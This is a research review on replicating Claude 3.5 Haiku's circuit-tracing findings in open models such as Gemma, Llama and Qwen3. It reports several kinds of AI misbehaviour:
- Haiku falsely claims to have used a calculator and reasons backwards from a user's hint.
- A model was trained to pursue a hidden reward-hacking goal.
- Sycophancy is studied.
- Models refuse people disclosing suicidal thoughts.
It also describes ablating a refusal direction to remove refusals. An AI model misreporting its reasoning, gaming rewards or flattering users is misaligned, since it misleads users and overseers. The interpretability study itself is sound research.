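Jacopin also tried mean-difference steering on three models, describing this as an exact replication of Maar and colleagues' protocol. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering cut the rhyme rate from 60% to 30%. Six lines stopped rhyming and none started, which implies that the test had about 20 lines. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at a lower strength raised the rhyme rate by 20 percentage points.

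Jacopin's rerun is a weak test of Maar and colleagues' main result because its protocol differs from theirs. Jacopin steered at the last token and at a fixed layer, about 80% of the way through the model. Maar and colleagues tried every layer and both positions, and found that steering at the last word usually works best in lower layers. They also counted how often the line took a *chosen* new rhyme, whereas a fall in the overall rhyme rate could just mean that steering disturbed the model.

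Jacopin also objects that the same multiplier produces very different changes in different models, since the vector's length was 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma-2-2B. This is less serious than it would be if activations were the same size in every model. The vector is the model's own average difference between two rhymes, so $m = 1.5$ always means one and a half times that difference. Comparing each vector's length with that of the activations it changes would show whether any confound remains.

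Jacopin got a similar negative result in his earlier paper, where all 2,520 of his attempts to redirect rhymes in Gemma-2-2B with mean-difference vectors failed. He added the vectors just before the rhyming word, not at the end of the first rhyming line, so the failure doesn't contradict the successes of Maar and colleagues. As of early October 2026, neither appears to have published a reply to the other.

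### How far the results are compatible

The newline has little or no influence on the rhyme in the small models that Jacopin tested, in any Llama or Qwen3 model that Ma and Rui patched, or in Gemma-3-12B. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the newline in only two model sizes. The claim "universal from 1 billion parameters" does not imply that small models work like Haiku at the newline.

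Jacopin's features had no effect at the last word, while vectors and patches did. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a vector or patch changes how the model represents the sound of "brick", early enough for later layers to pass the change on. A late feature that promotes "around" leaves that sound unchanged, so the model still uses the original word when it attends back to produce a rhyme.

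For the same reason, steering at the last word is weak evidence of planning. It has roughly the same effect as changing "brick" to "pain" in the prompt, and a model that chose its rhyme only at the last moment would respond the same way. As with Qwen3's "-ayed" features, this is forward planning only if a stored sound counts as a plan. The definition Maar and colleagues use allows that, but Haiku's features represent particular words.

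The experiment with "light" and "night" comes closest to testing for a representation of a particular word. The two words rhyme, so a vector that separates them can't work through the rhyme alone. The vector had a moderate effect in Gemma 3 27B and a smaller one in Gemma 2 9B. This suggests some representation of individual words, but the researchers tested only one first line, and the vector could also encode a difference in topic.

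For small models, the case for planning therefore rests on whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme, and the studies measure this differently:

| Study | How the researchers test the words before the rhyme | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Remove the first line and see whether the second still leads to its rhyme | Above chance in all 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Keep the first line and compare words written with and without steering | Little or no advantage for the steered words in Qwen3 |
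| Jacopin | No separate test: steer the newline and record how the line begins and ends | A new first word, but the old rhyme |

The Qwen3 results are compatible. When the first line is in view, a model can get the rhyme from it, so it hardly matters whether the words just before the rhyme help. Without the first line, even a slight tendency in those words toward a particular rhyme is detectable. The test by Maar and colleagues is therefore more sensitive, but it also picks up topical associations and stock phrases such as "golden light".

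Researchers could distinguish planning from late improvisation by varying when the steering vector takes effect. They could steer a small model at the last word of the first line, but block the effect until the model is about to write the last word of the second. If the model improvises, the new rhyme should appear about as often as when the steering is in effect throughout. If it plans, the late change should often fail or produce an awkward ending, because the words already written would lead toward a different rhyme.

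## Refusal, recognition of known names and unfaithful reasoning

The remaining Haiku cases mostly concern the model's behaviour as an assistant, such as declining a question, refusing a harmful request or showing its working. Much of this behaviour comes from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that answers users. Researchers have good causal evidence from open models for two of the cases, known names and refusal. Nearly all of that evidence comes from changing single directions in a model's activations, and attribution graphs have added little so far.

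### Known and unknown names

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises and writes that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced the start of the apology to "can't answer" features, which seem to be on by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball". Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

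The result on open models came first. Four months before the Haiku papers, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, described features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used sparse autoencoders and four kinds of names: basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature $j$, they compared how often it fired on the two groups:

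$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of names in a group on which the feature is active. A score of 1 means the feature fires on every known name and no unknown one. The researchers wanted a feature that works for more than one kind of name, such as basketball players, so they took each feature's lowest score across the four kinds and picked the feature for which it was highest. They chose the unknown-name feature the same way. The known-name feature fires on "Michael Jordan", and the unknown-name feature fires on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

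The researchers then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Steering with the unknown-name feature raised refusals to almost 100%, while steering with the known-name feature lowered them slightly. The steering was strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the activations it changed. A second test is more convincing because it adds no vector. The researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

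The study also found that, in Gemma, the unknown-name direction disrupts the attention heads that normally attend to a name and extract facts about it. Haiku's graphs couldn't show this step because they freeze attention.

Recognition of known names therefore reaches the causal grade in both Gemma and Llama. The experiments didn't test the more surprising half of the Haiku claim, that the model refuses by default. It remains open whether a chat format alone activates "can't answer" features in Gemma, and whether known-name features work by suppressing them. Activating the unknown-name feature made Gemma refuse a question about a famous basketball player, whereas activating the unfamiliar-name features in Haiku wasn't enough to make it refuse the Jordan question. Steering strength may explain the difference.

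### Base-model transcoders on tuned models

Ferrando and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2, but the autoencoders' features still controlled refusals in the chat version. The researchers take this as evidence that fine-tuning reuses a mechanism the base model already has.

This matters for attribution graphs because Google DeepMind's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, the open per-layer set for Gemma-2-2B, were also trained on the base model. Researchers still use them on the tuned version. *CodeCircuit* (2026) does so to predict whether the model's code is correct, and Hanna and colleagues provide a notebook demonstrating the transcoders on the tuned model.

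How well this works probably depends on whether a concept existed before fine-tuning. Anthropic's experience supports this. In the hidden-goal case, the transcoder was trained only on pretraining text, but its main feature for the hidden goal still fired in all 100 test dialogues. That subject had appeared in the model's pretraining data. For refusals, however, Lindsey and colleagues found very few relevant features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining text.

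If a trace of a refusal in the tuned Gemma-2-2B turns up no "harmful request" feature, that would be weak evidence that Gemma lacks one, because the transcoder may never have been trained on the activations needed to learn it.

Newer tools reduce the problem. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* has separate transcoders for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* demonstration uses the instruction-tuned 27B model to explore safety-relevant features. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) instead represents only the changes that fine-tuning made to models that learned to reason at length. The adapters' features were more often specific to reasoning or to a subject area than the neurons of either the base or the reasoning model.

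### Refusal and the missing answer token

Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because the mixture produces a toxic gas. In the graph for this prompt, features for particular dangers feed general "harmful request" features, and removing key groups of features made Haiku comply. Across 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features were consistently influential. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns many separate categories of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general response.

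Anthropic could trace this refusal because it had fine-tuned Claude to begin refusals with "I apologize", so the word "I" was a reasonable proxy for the decision. Other models' refusals are less predictable, so no single logit represents the decision to refuse. Gemma 2 may start with "Unfortunately", for example, and in many models "I" could just as well begin a helpful answer.

One remedy is to trace from a direction instead of a word. Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed that a single direction largely controls refusal in several instruction-tuned models. They computed it as the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones, much as Maar and colleagues computed their rhyme vectors. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives a direction $v$, and $z = v^{T} h$ measures how far an activation $h$ points in that direction. In an attribution graph, $v$ can replace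 the target feature's encoder vector, so that the edges show how much each feature contributes to $z$. The graph would explain why the model leans towards refusing, whichever word its response starts with. Circuit-tracer accepts directions as targets, so this already works with open transcoders.

#### Refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, applied the idea to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without transcoders, using the outputs of attention and MLP components as the nodes of their graphs. They looked for one circuit that builds up the refusal direction by a layer near the middle of the model, and another through which steering along that direction affects the output.

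To score a circuit, they compared a clean run, in which the model reads a harmful request normally, with a corrupted run, in which they removed the refusal direction throughout the model. They then kept the clean values only on the circuit's connections. If $m$ is the quantity of interest, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

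A circuit with 699 of about 261,000 connections had a faithfulness of 99% for the refusal direction. In a separate test, disabling the 3,000 highest-scoring connections lowered the log-odds of a refusal from 4.9 (a probability of about 99%) to −9.7. Restoring only $z$ at each token of the prompt raised them to 4.1, a recovery of 94%. Disabling random sets of connections had little effect.

The researchers repeated the analysis for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They used two directions, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations during the response. Steering with either direction reduced sycophancy. The table compares the circuits and uses 85% as the threshold for calling a circuit faithful.

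| | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Connected circuit that builds up the direction | 699 connections, 99% faithful | Prompt: 16,451 connections, faithful. Response: 14,656 connections, 77% |
| Circuit that carries steering to the output | 8,000 connections, 87% faithful | Response: 2,998 connections, 92% faithful |
| Role of the direction alone | Restoring it recovers 94% of the lost log-odds | Response: replacing it explains under a third of the natural change in behaviour |

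Steering along the response direction cut the average sycophancy score from 80 to 39, and the small circuit carried nearly all of that effect. But the direction accounts for less than a third of the difference made by instructing the model to be sycophantic. A direction can therefore control a behaviour without being the main way the model produces it. The study also found no small connected circuit that both faithfully builds up either sycophancy direction and strongly affects behaviour. This negative result is limited because the search covered only certain circuit sizes and the behavioural check used eight questions.

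The study gives causal evidence that a general internal signal determines whether Qwen refuses. It doesn't test the more specific claim about Haiku, that features for particular dangers feed into a general one, because it uses MLP outputs, which have no labels such as "toxic gas". Testing that claim requires features, and *CRaFT* (2026) already uses cross-layer transcoders to select refusal features.

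Lindsey and colleagues found several loose groups of refusal features in Haiku and concluded that the mechanism is more complicated than a single linear classifier, but in Qwen, one number per token recovers most of the effect. These findings could both be true if many features add up to one direction by the middle of the model. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also don't claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

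### Graphs of replies to suicidal disclosures

A refusal can also be the wrong response, for instance when someone discloses suicidal thoughts and needs support. In *Risk and Refusal* (October 2026), Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues published attribution graphs of how three small models respond to such disclosures. They selected 20 responses that a language model had judged inattentive to the person's distress.

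Because the responses had no answer token to trace, they traced up to ten distinctive content words in each response. They drew a graph for each word and merged the graphs so that features relevant to many of the words ranked highest. GPT-5 mini then labelled the features and grouped them into concepts.

| Model | Responses | Traced words that were the model's first choice | Recurring pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
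| Gemma-2-2B | 6 | 36 of 41 | Hedging and disclaimers, in five responses |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 44 of 54 | Forum formatting and personal disclosure, with apologies in four responses |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, traced through Qwen3-1.7B | 7 | 38 of 70 | Generic supportive phrases, only weakly connected to suicide risk |

In all three models, concepts related to distress or risk are present, but other patterns seem to shape the reply. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and Goel and colleagues present it only as one. They call the graphs descriptive and didn't intervene on any of the concepts. The evidence in the Qwen row is the weakest. Qwen2.5-1.5B has no open transcoders, so they fed its responses to Qwen3-1.7B and traced that model instead. In 32 of 70 cases, Qwen3 would have chosen a different word, and its graph may reflect how Qwen3 processes the text more than why Qwen2.5 wrote it.

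The graphs also don't test Haiku's refusal circuit, because the researchers selected responses for inattention rather than refusal. They propose comparing matched pairs of refusals and engaged replies, then intervening on the concepts that differ.

The same paper does have causal evidence on refusal, from larger models and without graphs. Goel and colleagues computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, excluding any that mentioned suicide or self-harm. Removing this direction from Llama-3.1-8B cut its refusal rate for suicidal disclosures from 30–39%, depending on the dataset, to under 1%. The datasets deliberately included many disclosures that the model had refused. Removing a random direction had little effect. Llama therefore seems to use a general refusal mechanism even when the user has not asked for anything harmful.

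When the researchers removed the direction, the share of replies with at least one flagged risk rose from 48% to 72% on Reddit posts. A response protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and flagged risks.

These interventions covered only two of the six open models with usable activations, because the other four seldom refused. Gemma-3-27B was one of those four, so even a large model may lack the behaviour that a replication needs.

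### Diagnosis, written reasoning and hidden goals

None of these studies looked for Haiku's other three mechanisms in an open model, so the lack of results is not a failed replication. The obstacles also vary by mechanism.

Diagnosis should be the easiest to try. A prompt describes a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and severe pain, and Haiku's suggested follow-up question is about visual disturbances. In the graph, features for her symptoms activate features for preeclampsia, a pregnancy complication not named in the prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited those features, the suggested question changed to one about decreased appetite, which fits another diagnosis. The circuit resembles the one for Dallas, with several clues instead of one, and the answer begins with a specific word. Existing tools could trace it in any model with enough medical knowledge.

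The case on written reasoning compares three calculations. When Haiku computes the square root of 0.64, its graph matches the steps it writes down. Haiku can't compute the cosine of 23,423. It writes that it used a calculator, but the graph shows no sign of a calculation. In the third prompt, a user suggests that five times this cosine is 4, and Haiku works backwards from 4 to give the cosine as 0.8. Inhibiting the features for 4 or 5 moved its answer away from 0.8, and changing the user's suggestion consistently changed the working to match.

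Replicating this would require an open model that writes out its steps and defers to the hint. Even then, a standard graph couldn't show why the model attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that sycophancy features may be involved, but the Qwen study doesn't settle this because it didn't examine written calculations.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* describes a reasoning model that proposed the answer 70 and then wrote "Wait", as if it had noticed a problem. In the graph, the word came mainly from features that promote expressions of hesitation, and the "70" itself made no meaningful contribution. The hesitation may therefore be partly a habit of style. But these graphs leave out the base model's own computation, which could have included a check of the answer.

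The hidden-goal finding is the hardest to replicate because it needs a specially trained model. Anthropic's variant was trained on invented research about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then learned to exploit some of them. One supposed bias was towards answers that told users to call the emergency services whenever the law came up. After a question about law schools, the model gave this advice in 42% of samples and urged the user to vote in another 56%. Inhibiting the bias features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

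The hidden goal didn't explain every biased answer. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the support came from ordinary recipe features, as if it had learned that habit separately in training. To study this in an open model, a team would first have to give it a similar goal. If the team then used transcoders trained on the model before that change, a goal feature could be missing only because the transcoders weren't trained on a model with the goal.

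## Model size and other explanations for the differences

Two-step recall appears in Gemma-2-2B, and features shared between languages appear in far smaller models. But no study has clearly shown a small open model building a line of verse around a word it has already chosen, as Haiku does. Size is the obvious explanation, since Haiku is presumably larger than these models, but comparing Haiku with Gemma or Qwen3 can't test it. The models also differ in training, and the studies differ in their tools and in how the researchers chose their examples.

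A better test compares models of different sizes from one family. Hanna and Ameisen did this with five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B parameters, on tasks much simpler than poetry.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" leads naturally to "an accountant". A model needs some information about the noun before it can write "an", so this is the simplest form of backward planning, just one word ahead.

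Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, and put one completed example before each to show the format. Of these descriptions, 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers report recall for each article separately. Recall of "an" is the share of the 105 "an" descriptions for which the model's most likely next word is "an". All five models had a recall of "a" above 80%, but they differed greatly on "an":

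| Model | Recall of "an" | Planning features on "an" descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Zero: they always choose "a" | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | Middling, and higher at 8B | Many when the model is right, notably fewer when it is wrong |
| 14B | Above 80% | Many in both cases, slightly fewer when it is wrong |

In a typical graph from the 14B model, features for accountants activate features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn activate features that promote "an". To find such planning features automatically, the researchers searched the features active on the final "is" and kept those that promote the expected noun or its beginning, as well as those with the noun in five of their ten most strongly activating texts. A manual search found largely the same features.

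The researchers call the circuits in the 4B and 8B models "nascent", because the parts exist but the models often don't activate them enough. They didn't test whether the connections from the planning features to later features are also weaker.

A low count of planning features could also mean that the model was about to write a different noun. A model about to write "bookkeeper", which is also a reasonable answer, would be right to choose "a" and would have few "accountant" features. Some of the apparent failures in the 4B and 8B models may therefore be correct articles for a different noun.

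### Changing the planning features

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the planning features affect the article by setting them to zero on descriptions that a model had got right and multiplying them by 5 on descriptions it had got wrong. They then repeated both interventions with all the model's other features frozen at their original values.

| Change to the planning features | Other features respond | Other features frozen |
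|---|---|---|
| Set to zero, where the model had chosen "an" | "An" becomes less likely | A smaller drop |
| Multiplied by 5, where the model should have chosen "an" | "An" becomes much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models | The change hurts about as often as it helps |

Freezing the other features tests a less interesting explanation. The decoder vectors of "accountant" features might simply point towards "an", because the two words often occur together. For a feature with activation $z$ and decoder vector $d$, multiplying by 5 adds $4z$ to the activation. The direct effect on the model's preference for "an" over "a" is then

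$$4z\; d^{T}(u_{\text{an}} - u_{\text{a}})$$

where $u_{\text{an}}$ and $u_{\text{a}}$ are the vectors with which the model scores the two articles. If this term were responsible, freezing the other features would make little difference. In fact it removed most of the benefit, so the effect must pass through later features, such as those that promote "an".

Two further checks support this. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't improve the choice of article. When the researchers strengthened the planning features in children's stories, the models often produced the planned noun but rarely put "a" or "an" in front of it. The features seem to represent the noun, and the model uses them to pick an article only where the sentence needs one.

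The interventions had almost no effect on descriptions where the correct article is "a". Since "a" is much more common in English than "an", a model can usually predict it correctly without first determining which noun will follow. Planning features are useful mainly when the correct article is the less common "an".

### Verbs and Spanish articles

Hanna and Ameisen use a second task to answer the possible objection that "an accountant" works like a single long word, which the model is only starting to spell. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should continue with "is 1". The phrase "is 1 dog" is much less plausible as a single word, and because the answer is a fixed number, the model has no alternative like "bookkeeper" to choose.

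On 360 such problems, the 0.6B and 1.7B models failed to produce "is", the 4B model scored just below chance, and the 8B and 14B models were always right. Zeroing the planning features made "is" less likely, and multiplying them by 5 made it more likely. As with the articles, the effects were weaker when the other features were frozen.

Qwen3-8B is perfect on "is" but only middling on "an", so Qwen3 has no single size at which planning appears. The researchers likewise conclude that models learn to plan separately for each task, starting with common or important ones.

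A third task gave weaker results. Given "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is"), the model should write "el pulpo" ("the octopus"). To choose between "el" and "la", it needs the noun's gender. On 411 nouns, recall of "la" rose with model size but never exceeded 60%. The models had few planning features, and changing those features had little effect. They fired on the *English* word, which has no gender.

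The researchers suspect that Qwen3 is not very good at Spanish. If so, a 14B model can have a working circuit for English articles but barely one for Spanish articles. Size helped in every task, but it wasn't enough without the right training.

None of these tasks is among the ten Haiku cases. Their results show that one-word planning improves with size in Qwen3. This makes it more plausible that planning over a whole line also improves with size, but that is still a guess.

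### Whether the small models can do the task

A small model might fail to prepare for a word because it can't work out what the word should be. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by giving the models the wrong verb. After "there are", small models still wrote the correct number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, so their problem was using the result to choose the verb. The 14B and 32B models often changed the number instead, to fit the verb they had been given.

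The evidence for nouns is less clear. When given the correct article, models larger than 4B produced the expected noun more than 80% of the time, but smaller models did so less often. Some of the failures at 0.6B and 1.7B may therefore occur because the models can't identify the noun.

Lack of ability is a bigger obstacle to replicating the Haiku cases themselves. Jacopin found that the small base models he used never rhymed on a bare prompt. With several rhyming lines before the gap, they rhymed up to 78% of the time, but this fell to between 1% and 26% when he required a rhyme they wouldn't normally choose. He also tried a grid navigation task, but the models did it too poorly for him to test planning.

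Hanna and Ameisen report that Qwen3 models up to 14B struggle with tasks like Haiku's unfaithful reasoning, so they could not study those tasks. In such cases, a finding may well fail to replicate because of model size, but only because there is no behaviour to trace. These cases do not show whether a larger and a smaller model that can both do a task would do it in the same way.

The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues describes both the behaviours and the mechanisms in small models as often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. If the behaviours are simpler, simpler mechanisms are to be expected.

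### Transcoder quality

Poor transcoders can't explain the trend in recall, because recall measures only what the model writes. They probably don't explain the rise in planning features either. The graphs of the larger Qwen3 models contain more unexplained error, which should make planning features harder to find at 14B, but Hanna and Ameisen found more of them there.

The same reasoning makes the *absence* of a mechanism at 14B less informative. An experiment on Chinese suggests that the transcoders miss relevant features. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like "head" in "four head of cattle", and the choice of measure word depends on the noun. The researchers wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words, then replaced the planning features of one sentence with those of another. The measure word changed as expected in about 20% of cases for the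 smallest model and 52% for the largest.

The graphs often contained no features for the particular measure word. But when the researchers froze all other features, the intervention was only about half as effective. Something in the later MLP layers must therefore have helped turn the planned noun into a measure word, even where the transcoders didn't represent it as a feature. Someone looking only at the graph could wrongly conclude that this step didn't exist.

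In Jacopin's steering experiments, Qwen3-0.6B responded more strongly than Qwen3-1.7B when both used the same kind of transcoder. He suggests that differences in how well transcoders are trained could confound any comparison between model sizes.

### How researchers look for features

Even with the same transcoder, two researchers can reach opposite conclusions if they select features differently. Jacopin steered Llama-3.2-1B with the five top-ranked features from a per-layer transcoder (PLT) and the five top-ranked from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The PLT features raised the probability of the target word by 0.986, while the CLT features had almost no effect.

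The ranking was responsible, because it had scored each CLT feature only by what the feature writes to its own layer, although CLT features also write to later layers. When Jacopin instead used the highest score at any layer, the CLT features raised the probability by between 0.87 and 0.92. On Gemma-2-2B, features chosen by this automatic ranking failed for both kinds of transcoder, while features picked by hand gave the target word a probability of 0.46.

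If Jacopin had tested only the CLT, with the original ranking, he might have concluded that Llama lacked the mechanism. This dependence on method is a serious problem for comparisons with Haiku, because Anthropic found Haiku's planning features by tracing graphs and most studies of open models have used other procedures. It is less of a problem for comparisons between Qwen3 models, because Hanna and Ameisen applied the same rule at every size.

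### Model family

Patching the newline works in Gemma-3-27B but not in the larger Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which is the best evidence that size does not fully explain the differences. Gemma 2 9B is smaller than all three, yet Maar and colleagues changed its rhymes by steering at the newline.

In all three families, larger models stored more information about the rhyme at the newline, even where they didn't use it. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word the model would write, then compared the probes' accuracy at the newline with their accuracy at the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, the newline's advantage grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was clearly above zero only in the largest model of each family.

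A difference in tokenisation might contribute. Qwen3 and Llama 3 treat a comma followed by a line break as one token, whereas Gemma 3 uses two. The "newline" token in Qwen3 therefore includes the comma and comes immediately after the last word of the line. But tokenisation alone can't produce the effect, because Gemma 3 splits the text in the same way at every size, and patching the newline did nothing at 12B or below.

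In Gemma-3-27B, the success rate of patching the newline at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs of first lines. This variation makes the size of the effect uncertain, but it is too small to explain the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models.

### How the models learn

Differences in training could explain why some large models plan and others don't. During pretraining, a model predicts each word of a text that someone else wrote. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the error slightly increases its loss on that word, but the text still supplies "an", and the model can predict the noun from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own output would strengthen it, because each word the model writes limits what it can write next.

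Reinforcement learning could plausibly explain a difference in planning between Haiku and the open models, but nobody has tested this. A direct test would measure planning in the same model at several points during reinforcement learning. The number of parameters would stay the same, so if the model started planning further ahead, size couldn't be the only cause.

Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models provide some indirect evidence. On the choice between "a" and "an", the base Qwen3 models did slightly better than the tuned ones from 1.7B upwards. On "is" and "are", the tuned models did much better. No base model reached high recall of "is", even at 14B, although the base models could work out the number. Testing only base models would therefore suggest that 14B parameters aren't enough for this task, even though 8B are enough for a tuned model.

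Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, since the article task resembles ordinary text and instruction tuning concentrates on mathematics. A negative result in a base model is therefore weak evidence about the tuned model of the same size. This limits comparisons with Haiku, a tuned assistant, because Jacopin's steering and patching experiments all used base models.

### The selection of Haiku's cases

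Anthropic published cases where its method worked, while studies of open models more often report a rate over a set of prompts. Comparing a successful example from Haiku with an average from Qwen3 exaggerates the difference between the models.

Choosing favourable examples probably doesn't explain all of the difference in rhyming. Planned words appeared in about half of Haiku's poems but in only a small minority of Qwen3-14B's couplets. The two groups of researchers counted differently, but the gap is wide. Anthropic also drew the 25 poems for its injection test at random, so its 70% success rate didn't come from picking poems that would work.

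However, Jacopin points out that the experiment that located Haiku's plan at the newline used a single poem. Haiku may rely on the newline in some poems and on the last word of the line in others, as Gemma-3-27B seems able to do. To compare the models fairly, someone would have to run the patching test on Haiku with the same couplets, which only Anthropic can do.

### How much larger Haiku is

Anthropic has not published Haiku's parameter count, so any estimate of how much smaller the open models are is a guess. Jacopin says his 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameter models are "two to three orders of magnitude" smaller than Haiku, but gives no source. If this were true of every model he tested, Haiku would have between 260 and 600 billion parameters.

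Hanna and Ameisen call Claude "vastly larger" than Gemma-2-2B but don't give a number. Ameisen works at Anthropic, so the description is probably informed, but it fits a wide range of sizes. Even a 50-billion-parameter model would be about twenty times as large as Gemma-2-2B.

We therefore cannot place Haiku on a curve drawn from open models. Even if Gemma 3 does begin to use the newline somewhere between 12 and 27 billion parameters, Haiku could be well above that range, or it could be within it and its planning could depend more on training than on size.

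### Open models above 14B

As of early October 2026, no published attribution-graph study appears to have looked for a Claude 3.5 Haiku mechanism in an open model larger than 14B. Hanna and Ameisen describe their Qwen3 work as the largest study of feature circuits in open models so far, and attribute the lack of larger studies to a shortage of open transcoders. Google DeepMind has since released transcoders for Gemma 3 27B, but other studies from 2026 used smaller models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* used Gemma-3-4b-it, and Patel and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B.

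Researchers have tested parts of some mechanisms in larger models with other methods. The clearest case is rhyme planning, which they tested in the steering and patching experiments on 27B, 32B and 70B models. For arithmetic, *Modular Arithmetic* reports separate pathways for different digits in Llama 3 70B, which resembles one aspect of Haiku's addition circuit. Neither line of work has shown the full Haiku mechanism. For rhyme, there is still no evidence that Gemma-3-27B has features for particular candidate words at the newline and that these features shape the line.

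Jacopin asks for the smallest model in which the whole rhyme result replicates, including those features. Gemma-3-27B is the obvious candidate. Patching its newline is most effective at layer 33, so a researcher could start by checking which transcoder features are active around that layer and whether any represent a word the model later writes.

### An experiment to separate size from tools

Gemma 3 would also be the best family for a broader test. It ranges from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, it has transcoders for both base and tuned models, and its use of the newline changes between 12B and 27B. The experiment could work as follows:

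1. Choose several hundred prompts before drawing any graphs. These should include couplets, two-step facts and choices between "a" and "an". Report results for all the prompts, and separately for those that every model answers correctly, so that differences in ability don't look like differences in mechanism.
2. Train transcoders of several widths for each model. Compare the models at an equal replacement score and a similar number of active features, because transcoders of equal width explain less of a larger model.
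3. Give the 27B model a deliberately coarse transcoder as well, to see which mechanisms disappear when only the tool gets worse.
4. Run activation patching on the same prompts, with no transcoder.

On the second step, Lindsey and colleagues found in their joint report that the best graphs come from starting with transcoders that have about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should contain, and then pruning. The amount of pruning should therefore also be similar across models.

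For planned words in couplets, the two explanations predict different results:

| | If size explains the difference | If the tools explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs at equal transcoder quality | Planned words at 27B but not at 4B | Planned words at both sizes |
| Coarse transcoder at 27B | At least some planned words remain | Planned words disappear |
| Patching the newline | Changes the ending at 27B only | Changes the ending at both sizes |

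The patching results from Ma and Rui already fill in the last row, and they support model size as the explanation. Something else that changes with size within the Gemma 3 family, such as the amount of training data, could also be responsible. Patching can't show whether the model stores a word like "rabbit" or only a rhyme sound.

The Jacobian lens, a newer tool, could help with that question because it translates a model's intermediate activations into words without a transcoder. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced lenses for 12 models, including members of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has lenses for the tuned Gemma-3-27B and for models as large as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. If "rabbit" were readable through the lens at the newline before the second line in Gemma-3-27B, that would be a good reason to look for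 a matching feature.

The lens can't replace the other steps. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that it shows which variables a model represents but little about how the model computes them. The model also may not use what the lens shows. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story by introducing an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the activations at the prompt's last token. The probes did fairly well on some models. But when the researchers replaced that token's activations at every layer with those from another prompt, the models switched to the other prompt's animal in less than 10% of cases.

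The experiment would also need a second model family. If planned words appeared in Gemma 3 at 27B but not in Qwen3 at 32B, greater size would be at most one of several requirements. A result from Gemma 3 alone would also not show how size matters in Claude. Anthropic could investigate that by patching the newline in Haiku and in smaller models trained the same way, without publishing any weights.
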